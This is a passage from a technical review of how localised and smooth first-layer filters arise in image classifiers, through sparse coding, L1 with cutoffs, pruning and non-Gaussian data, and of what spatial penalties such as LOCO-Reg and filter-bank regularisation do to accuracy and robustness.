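½ × Σ over pixels of (patch − Σ_k x_k × pattern_k)² + λ × Σ_k |x_k|

where x_k is the activity of unit k, or how much of its pattern goes into the sum. The absolute-value penalty acts on these activities, so it encourages the model to describe each patch with few patterns. It does not require the weights inside a pattern to be few or close together.

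A small example shows how sparse activity can lead to localised patterns without a spatial penalty. In a row of eight pixels, one has the value 1 and the rest are zero. If each pattern covers a single pixel, one pattern with an activity of 1 rebuilds the row. If the patterns are instead eight orthogonal sequences of plus and minus signs that span the whole row, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1, rebuilding the row takes all eight, with activities of 0.354 or −0.354. The absolute activities add up to 1 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, while the squared activities add up to 1 in both. The comparison would reverse if the row contained one of the spread-out sequences, so the result depends on photographs having many isolated features, such as edges.

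In a companion paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) show that the principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes are not localised. Principal components depend only on pixel variances and pairwise correlations, which suggests that localised patterns need some other property of the images. Rao and Ballard (1998) used a different objective to obtain fields similar to those from sparse coding, in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*. According to Huml and colleagues, sparse coding produces more fields with several elongated stripes and fewer simple blobs than are found in recordings from macaque cortex.

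### L1 with a cutoff

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) tests whether sparse weights could turn a fully connected image classifier into a locally connected one. The paper starts from a shallow convolutional network with one layer of 9 × 9 kernels followed by two fully connected layers. In the locally connected version, each first-layer unit has its own 243 weights (9 × 9 pixels in three colours). In the fully connected version, each first-layer unit is connected to all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, and the whole network has about 256 million weights.

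The training method, β-LASSO, has two steps in every update:

1. new weight = old weight − rate × (gradient of the training loss + λ × sign of the weight)
2. if the new weight's magnitude is below β × λ, set it to zero

The first step is ordinary L1. The second removes weights below a cutoff, and can remove far more than L1 would alone. Neyshabur used β = 50 and tried values of λ between 0.000001 and 0.00002. At λ = 0.00001 and the initial learning rate of 0.1, L1 moves a weight by 0.000001 per update, while the cutoff is 0.0005, 500 times as large. A removed weight can return only if a single update carries it past the cutoff. At that learning rate, this requires a gradient of at least 0.005. The required gradient grows as the learning rate falls during training, so later removals become close to permanent.

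The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| First layer and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.63 | 51.43 | 91.80 |
| Fully connected, L1 without cutoff (β = 0) | 82.45 | 55.58 | 93.80 |
| Fully connected, small cutoff (β = 1) | 82.52 | 55.96 | 93.66 |
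| Fully connected, large cutoff (β = 50) | 85.19 | 59.56 | 94.07 |
| Locally connected, ordinary training | 85.86 | 62.03 | 93.98 |
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 87.05 | 62.51 | 93.38 |

On CIFAR-10, plain L1 closes 3.8 points of the 7.2-percentage-point gap between the fully connected and locally connected networks, and the large cutoff closes 6.6. Reusing the weights across the image adds only 1.2 points here, compared with 7.4 in the 20-layer networks that Pogodin and colleagues trained, so the value of local wiring alone varies considerably between set-ups. To get the β-LASSO scores, Neyshabur trained for 4,000 passes through the data, tuned λ for each dataset and chose it separately for the convolutional and fully connected layers.

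Ordinary training produced dense filters whose neighbouring weights tended to have similar values. With β-LASSO, the non-zero weights clustered in small regions, much like the patches of the locally connected network. The first layer kept fewer non-zero weights than the locally connected one has, an average of fewer than 243 out of 3,072 per unit. The non-zero weights within a region had gaps between them, so these filters are sparse and localised but not connected, like the checkerboard filter B in the 6 × 6 grids.

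Neyshabur attributes the gaps to the similarity of adjacent pixels. Suppose that adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.95 and that the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step. If a unit already takes input from one pixel, the best linear prediction from that pixel leaves about 10% of its neighbour's variance unexplained (1 − 0.95²). For a pixel three steps away, it leaves about 26% unexplained. L1 penalises a weight of a given size equally at either pixel, so the unit gains more new information by skipping the immediate neighbour.

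The similarity of adjacent pixels cannot fully explain localised filters. A pixel explains only 13% of the variance of a pixel 20 steps away, so if a unit's weights depended only on how much new information each pixel adds, they would spread over the entire image. Nearby pixels must be useful in combination for some other reason.

### Shuffling the pixels

Like L1, the cutoff ignores pixel order, so β-LASSO performs equally well if every image has its pixels shuffled in the same way, as Neyshabur points out. A row of eight shows how the same filter looks local in one order and scattered in the other:

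```
Original order      1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
Filter              0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0

Shuffled order      5 2 8 3 1 7 4 6
The same filter     1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0
```

A fully connected network can learn which pixels are neighbours from how their values vary together across the training images. If the pixels of each image were shuffled in a different random order, every pair of positions would have the same relationship on average, and no training method could recover the neighbourhoods.

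The same shuffle can show how a spatial penalty helps. In the example, shuffling raises the total variation from 2 to 5, so on shuffled images the penalty would be higher for a filter that suits the data. A locally connected or convolutional layer would also combine the wrong groups of pixels. If a spatial penalty improves accuracy equally on original and shuffled images, its benefit comes from shrinking or removing weights. Only the part of the gain that disappears after shuffling comes from information about position.

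Data augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training images, complicates the shuffled-pixel argument. Common alterations, such as shifts and rotations, depend on where each pixel is, so a network trained on shifted copies gets information about position from the data even if its penalty contains none. Neyshabur used augmentation, so the argument holds for those experiments only if the shuffle comes after the alterations.

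### Pruning a fully connected network

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, avoided augmentation for this reason, and they used no sparsity penalty either. Their data were almost 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, a set known as ImageNet32. They trained a network with three fully connected hidden layers of 1,024 units each and then applied iterative magnitude pruning:

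1. Train the network for 100,000 steps.
2. In each hidden layer, remove the 30% of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes.
3. Return the other weights to the values they had after the first 1,000 steps, and train again.

Each round keeps 70% of the remaining weights, so about 1% are left after 13 rounds. By then accuracy on held-out images had risen from less than 9% to more than 12%. Both figures are low, but random guessing among 1,000 categories would give 0.1%.

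To measure locality, Pellegrini and Biroli took the pixels that still had a weight to the same unit and counted the pairs at each displacement, such as two pixels to the right and one down. In a row of eight, the filter 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 has three pairs one step apart, two pairs two steps apart and one pair three steps apart. The filter 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 also has six pairs, but none are adjacent and one spans seven steps. An image contains more close pairs than distant ones, so a peak at short displacements does not prove locality on its own. A 32 × 32 grid, for example, has 992 horizontal pairs one column apart and 512 pairs 16 columns apart. Pellegrini and Biroli therefore compared their counts with those for random connections, which were far less concentrated at short displacements.

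The units that kept the most weights had the clearest structure, and removing them harmed accuracy more than removing units with few weights. Many of their filters consisted of horizontal or vertical lines, with positive and negative weights alternating across the line, as in an edge detector. Some filters were not strictly localised, because they had two patches that mirrored each other across the vertical midline or because they followed the edges of the image. Units with about 20 surviving weights lacked such clear structure.

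This local structure disappeared when the training set was too small. As Pellegrini and Biroli cut the set in stages to 2% of its original size, the gain in accuracy from pruning shrank to nothing, and the surviving weights came to look randomly selected. They suggest that random fluctuations in the weights become as large as the useful pattern, so magnitude no longer indicates which weights matter. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, less than 5% as many as ImageNet32, yet β-LASSO produced local filters on it. Augmentation may explain this, since it supplied many variations of each image.

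Whether local filters appear also depends on the labels. Pellegrini and Biroli merged the 1,000 categories into ten meaningful groups, such as "dog" and "device", and separately into ten arbitrary ones. The network reached over 36% accuracy on the meaningful groups but at most 13% on the arbitrary ones, where chance is 10%. Pruning improved accuracy and left local filters only for the meaningful groups, although the images were the same. The statistics of the images are therefore not enough to produce local filters, and the network also has to learn something about the images that carries over to new ones.

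The pruning method also affects how local the filters become. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Neural Network Pruning Denoises the Features and Makes Local Connectivity Emerge* (2022), compares several methods and finds iterative pruning particularly effective. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted a bell-shaped surface to each unit's displacement counts and used its width to measure locality. Ten rounds of pruning, which removed 97.2% of the weights, gave narrower fields than removing the same share at once. Random removal gave much less local structure than either.

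### Sharp edges are necessary

Redman and colleagues also tested whether pairwise correlations between pixels are enough to produce local filters. They drew artificial images from a Gaussian distribution with the same average image and covariances as ImageNet32, but no other structure. These images have no sharp edges. When they trained and pruned a network on them, the surviving weights were diffuse and the fields significantly wider. So pairwise correlations are not enough for pruning to find local fields, just as they are not enough to make principal components local.

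With suitable images, a fully connected network needs neither pruning nor a penalty. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, generated random images by drawing a smooth Gaussian image z and passing each pixel through a function that levels off at both ends:

x = erf(g × z / √2) / Z

Here erf is an S-shaped function, Z keeps the variance at 1, and g controls the sharpness. When g is small, the image stays close to Gaussian and looks blurred. When g is large, most pixels take one of two values, with sharp borders between the regions. The network had to distinguish images with correlations over about 10% of the width from images with correlations over 20%.

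With 28 × 28 images and 100 hidden units, the network exceeded 98% accuracy. About half of its filters were localised, and the rest were waves that covered the whole image. In related experiments, the localised filters tiled the image and resembled the kernels of a convolutional network trained on the same task. On Gaussian images with the same covariances, accuracy was slightly lower and all the filters were waves.

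Ingrosso and Goldt quantify localisation with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²

A filter with n equal weights and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of 1/n, so a patch of nine pixels scores 0.11 and a flat filter over 784 pixels scores 0.0013. But the ratio does not depend on where the weights are, so the row 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 and the scattered row 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 both score 0.25. A high value shows that a filter is concentrated on a few pixels. Checking whether those pixels are close together requires looking at the filter or using a measure such as the displacement counts.

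In a simplified model with one unit, Ingrosso and Goldt split the average change in the weights into two parts. The first part depends on the covariances, and it leads to filters made of a few waves when the images have the same statistics at every position. The second part depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which is the average product of four pixels minus what their pairwise correlations would predict. This cumulant is zero for Gaussian images. When they left the second part out of the equation, the filter failed to localise at any level of sharpness.

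These experiments used a lot of data. Some trained the network on new images at every step, and one with 20 × 20 images used a training set of 40 million. According to Ingrosso and Goldt, fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification do not develop convolutional structure without pruning or special regularisation.

### How one region outgrows the others

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, explain the process for a single ReLU unit on a similar task. Early in training, and apart from a constant factor, its weights change at the rate

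φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁) w

where w is the list of weights, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes. If each pixel has variance 1, a is the correlation between a pixel and the unit's sum for images of the second class. The second term limits the size of the weights, and φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, determines their shape. For Gaussian pixels φ is a straight line, while for pixels that are always +1 or −1 it curves upwards:

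| Correlation a | φ for Gaussian pixels | φ for two-valued pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.436 |
| 0.8 | 0.638 | 0.818 |

Between the first and last rows, the correlation rises eightfold. The push on the weight also rises eightfold for Gaussian pixels, but about tenfold for two-valued ones. With two-valued pixels, a region that starts slightly ahead therefore gets a disproportionately large push, and the other weights fall behind until only one region is left. Lufkin and colleagues used the equation to predict from the starting weights where the peak would form, and were right in 26 of 28 simulations.

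The shape of φ depends mainly on the kurtosis of the pixel values, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. Excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, its value for a Gaussian. A distribution with two equally common values has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. Distributions with many values near zero and a few extreme ones have positive excess kurtosis. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that the filter localises if the excess kurtosis is sufficiently negative and does not if it is sufficiently positive. This matches their simulations, where the inverse participation ratio is near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

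This conclusion assumes that distant pixels are nearly independent, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that each image is as likely as its negative. Elliptical distributions, such as Gaussian images each multiplied by a random contrast, can break the first assumption. Lufkin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such data lead to wave-shaped filters, however far the pixel values are from Gaussian. In networks with several units and a trainable second layer, some filters remained wave-shaped even when the data favoured localised ones. None of the simulations produced the oriented filters typically learned from photographs, so the theory explains localisation better than edge detectors.

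Photographs may also behave differently from these artificial images. Redman and colleagues found that local fields formed on ImageNet32 while the kurtosis of the units' sums was above 3, which they say contrasts with the theory. But the theory's condition concerns the values of single pixels, and their kurtosis can be quite different from that of a sum. A filter that detects edges gives a sum near zero for most photographs and a large one for a few, so the kurtosis of the sum is high whatever the distribution of the pixels. Lufkin and colleagues also argue that the kurtosis of the sum is a poor guide to localisation. The two results may therefore be compatible, but a direct test would have to compare the kurtosis of the pixels with the locality of the filters on real photographs.

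Redman and colleagues propose that pruning localises filters by making the units' sums less and less Gaussian. They removed weights one at a time and recalculated the kurtosis. On average, removing the weights that pruning was about to discard made the sum less Gaussian, while removing those it kept for later rounds made it more Gaussian. Until the seventh round was over, for example, removing the weights that would be discarded in the eighth made the sum more Gaussian. This fits the proposal but does not explain how pruning by magnitude selects the right weights, since they found no strong link between a weight's magnitude and its effect on kurtosis.

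### Learned patches and imposed ones

A recent experiment on sound suggests that imposing local filters can help even if a network can learn them from data. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses SHD, a set of spoken digits converted into electrical pulses in many frequency channels. Networks whose units received input from every channel did worse on test data than networks with structured receptive fields, despite having many more connections. An L1 penalty raised the fully connected networks' test accuracy and reduced overfitting, but they still did worse than the structured ones. Similarly, plain L1 on CIFAR-10 recovered only about half of the advantage of local wiring before Neyshabur added the large cutoff.

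*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a convolutional layer has a regularising effect because each unit reads few inputs, and that this effect remains without weight reuse or pooling (averaging over positions). The model in its appendix gives every unit its own weights on a fixed set of m inputs. These inputs need not be neighbours, so the argument supports small receptive fields more directly than it supports connected patches.

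A fixed patch or a spatial penalty builds in locality, which a network trained with L1 or pruning has to learn from the images. Building it in should help most when training data are scarce, since that is when Pellegrini and Biroli's filters lost their local structure. A spatial penalty can also fill the gaps that β-LASSO leaves between neighbouring weights, but if the gaps are there because the missing pixels add little information, filling them may make a filter look tidier without improving the network's accuracy.

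## What do spatial penalties cost or gain in the accuracy of image classifiers?

In published tests on image classifiers, spatial penalties raised accuracy by many percentage points when each class had only a few training images, and usually by less than one point on standard datasets with thousands of images per class. The main studies, from 2019, penalised several convolutional layers at once, so they do not show what a penalty on the first layer alone would do.

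### Why the amount of data matters

A penalty reduces variance but adds bias. Variance is the error due to the particular training examples, since another sample would have produced different weights. Bias is the error that remains on average over all possible samples, because the penalty pulls the weights away from their best values. According to *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, a complex network overfits when its training set contains little information, and a simple network underfits when its training set contains a lot.

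In linear regression the trade can be calculated. Take a pattern of weights whose best strength is w, and let v be the variance of the images along it, n the number of examples and s² the variance of the noise in the labels. If the penalty keeps a share k = v / (v + λc) of the unpenalised strength, the expected squared error is about

(1 − k)² × w² + k² × s² / (n × v)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The table uses the finest wave from the earlier smoothness example, with w = 0.1 and v = s² = 1. The penalty on squared differences kept 20% of that wave.

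| Training examples | Error without penalty | Squared bias with penalty | Variance with penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0064 | 0.004 | 0.0104 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0.0068 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0064 | 0.00004 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 0.000004 | 0.0064 |

The penalty cuts the error to about a tenth with 10 examples, breaks even at about 150, and makes the error 64 times as large with 10,000. The error is lowest when

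λc = s² / (n × w²)

so the best penalty falls in proportion to the number of examples. It is also higher for patterns that contribute little to the best filter. A smoothness penalty is therefore a good prior only if fine detail really is weak in the best filter.

The regularising effect of built-in locality also depends on the data. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* proves that small receptive fields have this effect when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. It also proves that on some datasets a network with small receptive fields can fit the training labels perfectly and still satisfy the stability condition on which the first result relies. This happens when a single threshold can separate individual patches from all the others, and patches from CIFAR-10 are hard to separate in this way.

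### Early work on fully connected networks

*Weight smoothing to improve network generalization* (Jean and Wang, 1994) proposed a smoothing algorithm for fully connected networks whose inputs lie on a grid and vary together with their neighbours. *A Performance Evaluation of Variations to the Standard Back-propagation Algorithm* (Bebis, 1995) compared weight decay, cross-validation and weight smoothing on two real-world databases. Combining all three worked significantly better than using any one alone, but this doesn't show how much smoothing adds to the other two.

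### A prior learned from trained networks

Feinman and Lake tested their learned smoothness prior on tasks with very few images. Their network had three convolutional layers, with 5, 10 and 8 kernels of 5 × 5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer. They estimated Σ for each convolutional layer from 20 classes of silhouettes, then trained a new network on ten other classes, penalising all three convolutional layers at the same strength. They compared this with ordinary weight decay and chose the strength for each method by a grid search on validation images.

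| Task | Training images per class | Test images | Weight decay | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 3 | 60 | 53.0% | 82.1% |
| Ten classes from Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 200 | 70.0% | 77.6% |

These figures are averages over ten training runs. The second task used photographs, but the covariances still came from silhouettes, so some of the structure carried over to a different kind of image. Feinman and Lake made this transfer easier by choosing classes with a single central object and a distinct background. They also gave the silhouettes randomly coloured backgrounds, because edge detectors learned on white backgrounds would probably not suit photographs.

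The comparison favours the learned prior because its covariances contain information from nearly 500 silhouettes that the weight-decay network never received. Feinman and Lake did not compare it with a fixed smoothness penalty, or with a network that started from the silhouette-trained kernels. The gain could therefore come partly from relationships in Σ other than smoothness, such as those between colour channels.

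The kernels trained with the prior looked like random samples from the fitted Gaussian. Feinman and Lake did not show them beside kernels trained with weight decay, and they did not test the first layer separately. They also note that a Gaussian is a poor model of AlexNet's 11 × 11 kernels, many of which look like striped edge detectors. This limits the method for large kernels, which have the most room for visible structure.

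### Heavier penalties away from the centre

*Locality-Promoting Representation Learning* (Schneider, 2019) starts from the observation that in the lower layers of five pretrained classifiers, the centre weight of a 3 × 3 kernel was larger than the weight to its left in 53% to 81% of cases, depending on the network. The pattern was mostly weaker in the upper layers, where the centre weight was larger in only 48% of cases for InceptionV3.

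Schneider's LOCO-Reg is weight decay with a different strength for the centre, its four direct neighbours and the four corners:

(λ / Z) × (centre² + γ × Σ neighbours² + η × Σ corners²)

where Z = (1 + 4γ + 4η) / 9 keeps the average strength at λ. With γ = 1.8 and η = 2.13, the centre gets 0.54 times the average strength, its neighbours 0.97 and the corners 1.15, so the main effect is to relax the decay on the centre weight. Schneider argues that the strength at each position should be inversely proportional to the square of the best weight there, which matches the formula λc = s² / (n × w²). These settings would suit kernels whose centre weights are about 1.5 times as large as their corner weights.

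The table shows percent accuracy, first with weight decay and then with LOCO-Reg, each at its best setting. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | MobileNet variant | ResNet-10 | VGG variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.88 → 87.21 | 92.36 → 92.53 | 88.58 → 88.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.82 → 61.99 | 71.56 → 71.98 | 65.99 → 66.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.03 → 94.08 | 95.04 → 95.15 | 94.26 → 94.37 |

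Schneider trained 15 networks per setting, more than in most such studies, but the gains are still hard to distinguish from noise. The LOCO-Reg figure is the best of eight settings, while the weight-decay figure is the best of four. Schneider mentions only the standard split into training and test images, so the settings were probably chosen by test accuracy. Two tables in the paper give 87.90% and 87.61% for what appears to be the same weight-decay baseline, a difference of 0.29 points, which is larger than six of the nine gains.

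A reversed penalty gives clearer evidence that position matters. When Schneider penalised the centre most and the corners least, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 87.90% to 86.77%.

LOCO-Reg also helped more consistently with larger kernels, raising accuracy from 86.6% to 87.4% at 5 × 5 and from 85.6% to 86.4% at 7 × 7. Schneider describes this as a CIFAR-100 experiment, but the accuracies fit CIFAR-10. If the experiment used CIFAR-10, the larger kernels had lowered accuracy, and the penalty recovered only part of the loss. Schneider shows no kernels trained with LOCO-Reg and did not apply it to the first layer alone.

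### Pulling kernels towards known filters

Ayyoubzadeh and Wu (2019), in *Filter Bank Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, specified the desired filters in advance. Their bank contains 70 Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade towards the edges, and 48 other standard detectors of edges, spots and textures. At every training step, the method finds the filter in the bank nearest to each kernel and adds

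penalty = Σ over kernels of (sum of squared differences from the nearest filter)

The penalty pulls each kernel towards an edge or texture detector in a filter bank, instead of towards zero. These filters have a fixed size, so a kernel cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking. Several kernels may converge on the same filter, so Ayyoubzadeh and Wu added an orthogonality penalty, which rises when kernels overlap.

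On MNIST they penalised the first three of five convolutional layers, and the error rate fell from 0.52% to 0.34%. On CIFAR-10 they penalised the four layers with kernels larger than 3 × 3. They used a similar network for Caltech-101, which has 101 categories of 40 to 800 photographs each. The next table gives the best accuracy, in percent, among the penalty strengths they tried.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 |
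|---|---|---|
| None | 89.43 | 72.35 |
| L1 | 89.93 | 74.27 |
| Weight decay | 90.75 | 73.11 |
| Orthogonality alone | 90.55 | 75.65 |
| Filter bank alone | 89.14 | not reported |
| Filter bank and orthogonality | 91.06 | 76.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the filter bank alone did slightly worse than no penalty at the only penalty strength Ayyoubzadeh and Wu list. Comparing runs with the same orthogonality strength isolates the filter bank's contribution. Adding it changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +3.0 points on Caltech-101, and by −0.55 and +0.47 points in the only two such comparisons on CIFAR-10.

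Ayyoubzadeh and Wu chose the best penalty strengths using the test images and did not report how much accuracy varied between runs. Their combined penalty beat weight decay by 0.31 points on CIFAR-10. In *Total Variation Optimization Layers for Computer Vision* (2022), five runs of another CIFAR-10 network had a standard deviation of 0.18 points. If accuracy varied that much here, two runs of the same network would differ by at least 0.31 points about one time in five.

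The paper shows second-layer kernels at different orthogonality strengths, but no first-layer kernels before and after the penalty. It also shows first-layer outputs for a few test images, which look sparser and more directional with the filter bank. These images are not a representative sample, because the network with the filter bank classified all of them correctly and the comparison network misclassified all of them.

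One experiment varied only the size of the first-layer kernels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has small images, peaked at 90.90% with 7 × 7 kernels. It was lowest, at 88.41%, with 11 × 11 kernels, which have the most room for a recognisable pattern.

### Do the gains shrink with more data?

Spatial penalties beat weight decay by 29.1 points with three silhouettes per class, 7.6 with ten photographs per class, 3.5 on Caltech-101 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The bias-variance account predicts this order, but the penalties, networks and image sizes also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

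Pogodin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of a related constraint, weight reuse. They compared a convolutional network with a locally connected version, which lacks the constraint. When they trained the locally connected version on 16 shifted copies of each image, the convolutional network's lead fell from 7.4 points to 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 4.6 on Tiny ImageNet. The extra examples thus replaced about half of the constraint's benefit, although shifted copies are less varied than new photographs.

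Another experiment used a looser form of weight reuse, averaging the weights within groups of units after every batch. This reached 41.6% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 38.6% for the fully convolutional network. So an exact constraint can be too strict even when the idea behind it is sound, which is one reason to prefer a penalty with adjustable strength.

### Large kernels, patch filters and total variation

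More recent classifiers have larger kernels, so a spatial prior can act on more weights in each kernel. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, studied networks with kernels of up to 15 × 15 pixels that each read a single channel. In trained networks, weights near the centre of the kernel varied most and neighbouring weights were correlated. The researchers wrote a formula for such covariances and used it to draw the starting kernels.

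This often improved accuracy by more than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and in short training runs on ImageNet. The gain was small in full ImageNet training, and 3 × 3 kernels had little structure to exploit. In some cases, networks that kept these random kernels unchanged did better than networks that started from ordinary random kernels and trained them.

Unlike a penalty, a structured initialization stops acting once training begins, so plentiful data can override it. It should also leave less noise in the patterns that training barely corrects, but Trockman and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the roughness of the trained filters. The kernels they studied also come after the first layer, which takes the pixels as input.

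Vision transformers have large first-layer filters. They cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, computing each number with its own filter and using the same filters for every patch. The models in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) use patches of 16 × 16 or 14 × 14 pixels, so each filter has 768 or 588 weights for colour images, compared with 363 in AlexNet. There appears to be no controlled test of how a spatial penalty on these filters affects accuracy.

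The same gap exists for total-variation penalties on the first-layer weights of image classifiers. Several papers apply similar penalties elsewhere:

- *Total Variation Optimization Layers for Computer Vision* smooths the outputs of layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.61% with smoothing and 93.51% without, a difference well within the variation between runs.
- *Generalization Error Analysis of Neural networks with Gradient Based Regularization* (2021) penalises the total variation of the function that the network computes, which concerns how its output changes with the input.
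- *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning* (2025) penalises absolute differences between weights, but the differences are between neighbouring output channels. This makes one kernel similar to the next without smoothing the pattern inside either.
- *Beyond topography* (2025) arranges 121 units in an 11 × 11 grid and encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights. Each unit's own filter can stay rough.
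- *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) smooths weights within an image-shaped grid and describes the results as interpretable by eye. These are the weights of the final classification layer.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Accuracy usually changes with penalty strength in one of two ways, depending on the amount of data:

```
Few training images              Many training images

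accuracy                         accuracy
  |           * *                  | * * * * *
  |        *       *               |           *
  |      *           *             |             *
  | * *                *           |               *
  |                      *         |                 *
  +------------------------        +------------------------
   0    penalty strength            0    penalty strength
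```

When there are few training images, strengthening the penalty first raises accuracy by reducing variance, then lowers it by adding bias. With many images, there is little variance to reduce, so the penalty has almost no effect until it is strong enough to lower accuracy. Ayyoubzadeh and Wu's results for L1 on Caltech-101 roughly follow the left-hand curve. Accuracy was 72.35% without the penalty, rose to 74.27% at a strength of 0.000001, then fell to 70.81% at 0.00001 and 56.45% at 0.001.

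The best strength can differ between layers because their inputs have different variances and their filters have different numbers of weights. The prior may also suit one layer better than another, since Schneider found large centre weights mainly in the lower layers. A practical search goes through the layers in turn:

1. Set aside some of the training images and use them to tune ordinary weight decay, so that the baseline is as strong as possible.
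2. Add the spatial penalty to the first layer only. Try zero and several strengths, each three to ten times the last, with several random starts for each.
3. Keep the best strength and repeat the search for the next layer. Then check whether the best value for the first layer has changed.
4. Retrain on all the training images with the chosen strengths, and use the test images once.

With five strengths and four layers, this means testing 20 settings plus the rechecks, instead of the 625 in a full search. The shorter search can miss the best combination if the layers' penalties interact strongly. For a study of first-layer filters, the first two steps also provide the comparison that the 2019 papers lack.

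The held-out set needs to be large enough to detect the expected gain in accuracy. Pogodin and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to tune their settings, then trained on all 50,000. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 5,000 images is 0.42 points, as large as most of the gains from LOCO-Reg. Feinman and Lake had only 30 silhouettes for validation, which gives a standard error of about 7 points at 80% accuracy. Comparing two networks on the same images reduces this noise, because images that are easy or hard for both networks don't affect the difference in accuracy.

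Someone who wants tidy filters as well as accuracy can choose the strongest penalty whose held-out accuracy is within one standard error of the best. Accuracy often changes little around the best strength, which leaves room for a stronger penalty. In Schneider's weight-decay runs with ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy stayed between 71.0% and 71.6% while the strength rose fourfold, from 0.0005 to 0.002.

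## Do smoother filters make a network more robust?

A network is robust if small or irrelevant changes to an image do not alter its answer. Some researchers test this with common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog or altered contrast. Others use adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for a slight change that makes the network misclassify the image. Smoothing the first layer helps mainly against changes made of fine detail, as the arithmetic of two small kernels shows.

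### What a kernel lets through

The kernel (1, 1, 1)/3 averages three neighbouring pixels, while (1, −2, 1)/3 compares a pixel with the two beside it. Their squared differences between neighbouring weights add up to 0 and 2, so a smoothness penalty favours the first. On a constant input of 1, the averaging kernel gives 1 and the comparing kernel gives (1 − 2 + 1)/3 = 0. On an input that alternates between +1 and −1, their outputs at a +1 pixel are

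(−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3 and (−1 − 2 − 1)/3 = −4/3

The averaging kernel shrinks the alternating pattern to a third of its size, and the comparing kernel enlarges it by a third. A kernel of the form (a, b, a) multiplies a wave that repeats every N pixels by b + 2a cos(2π/N). These factors make up the kernel's frequency response.

| Wave repeats every | (1, 1, 1)/3 | (1, −2, 1)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| never (constant) | 1 | 0 |
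| 16 pixels | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 8 pixels | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 4 pixels | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 pixels | −0.33 | −1.33 |

Suppose an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03 from pixel to pixel across a grey area. The averaging kernel's output then changes by 0.01 and the comparing kernel's by 0.04. If the attacker brightens every pixel by 0.03 instead, the averaging kernel's output changes by the full 0.03, while the comparing kernel's output stays the same.

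An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε, in any pattern, will add ε where the weight is positive and subtract it where negative. That changes the unit's sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.03 for the averaging kernel and 0.04 for the comparing kernel. Against this attacker, the smooth kernel's advantage falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 4/3.

### Mixing the weights of a trained kernel

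In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested whether smoothing first-layer kernels makes an image classifier harder to attack. They first split CIFAR-10 images into coarse and fine parts. Networks trained only on the coarse parts classified 62% to 77% of the original test images correctly, depending on where the split fell. Networks trained only on the fine parts got 9% to 20% right, where chance is 10%.

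A normally trained network can still depend on the fine part. Wang and colleagues show eight test images that their network classified correctly but whose coarse versions it misclassified. To a person, each coarse version looks almost the same as the original. An attacker who is allowed a large enough change to remove the fine part can always change the network's answer on such an image, so accuracy and robustness conflict there.

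They also compared the first-layer kernels of an ordinary network with those of one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The kernels of the second network looked smoother. To find out whether smoothness itself helps, they took trained networks and changed each first-layer weight without any further training:

new weight = old weight + ρ × (sum of its eight neighbours)

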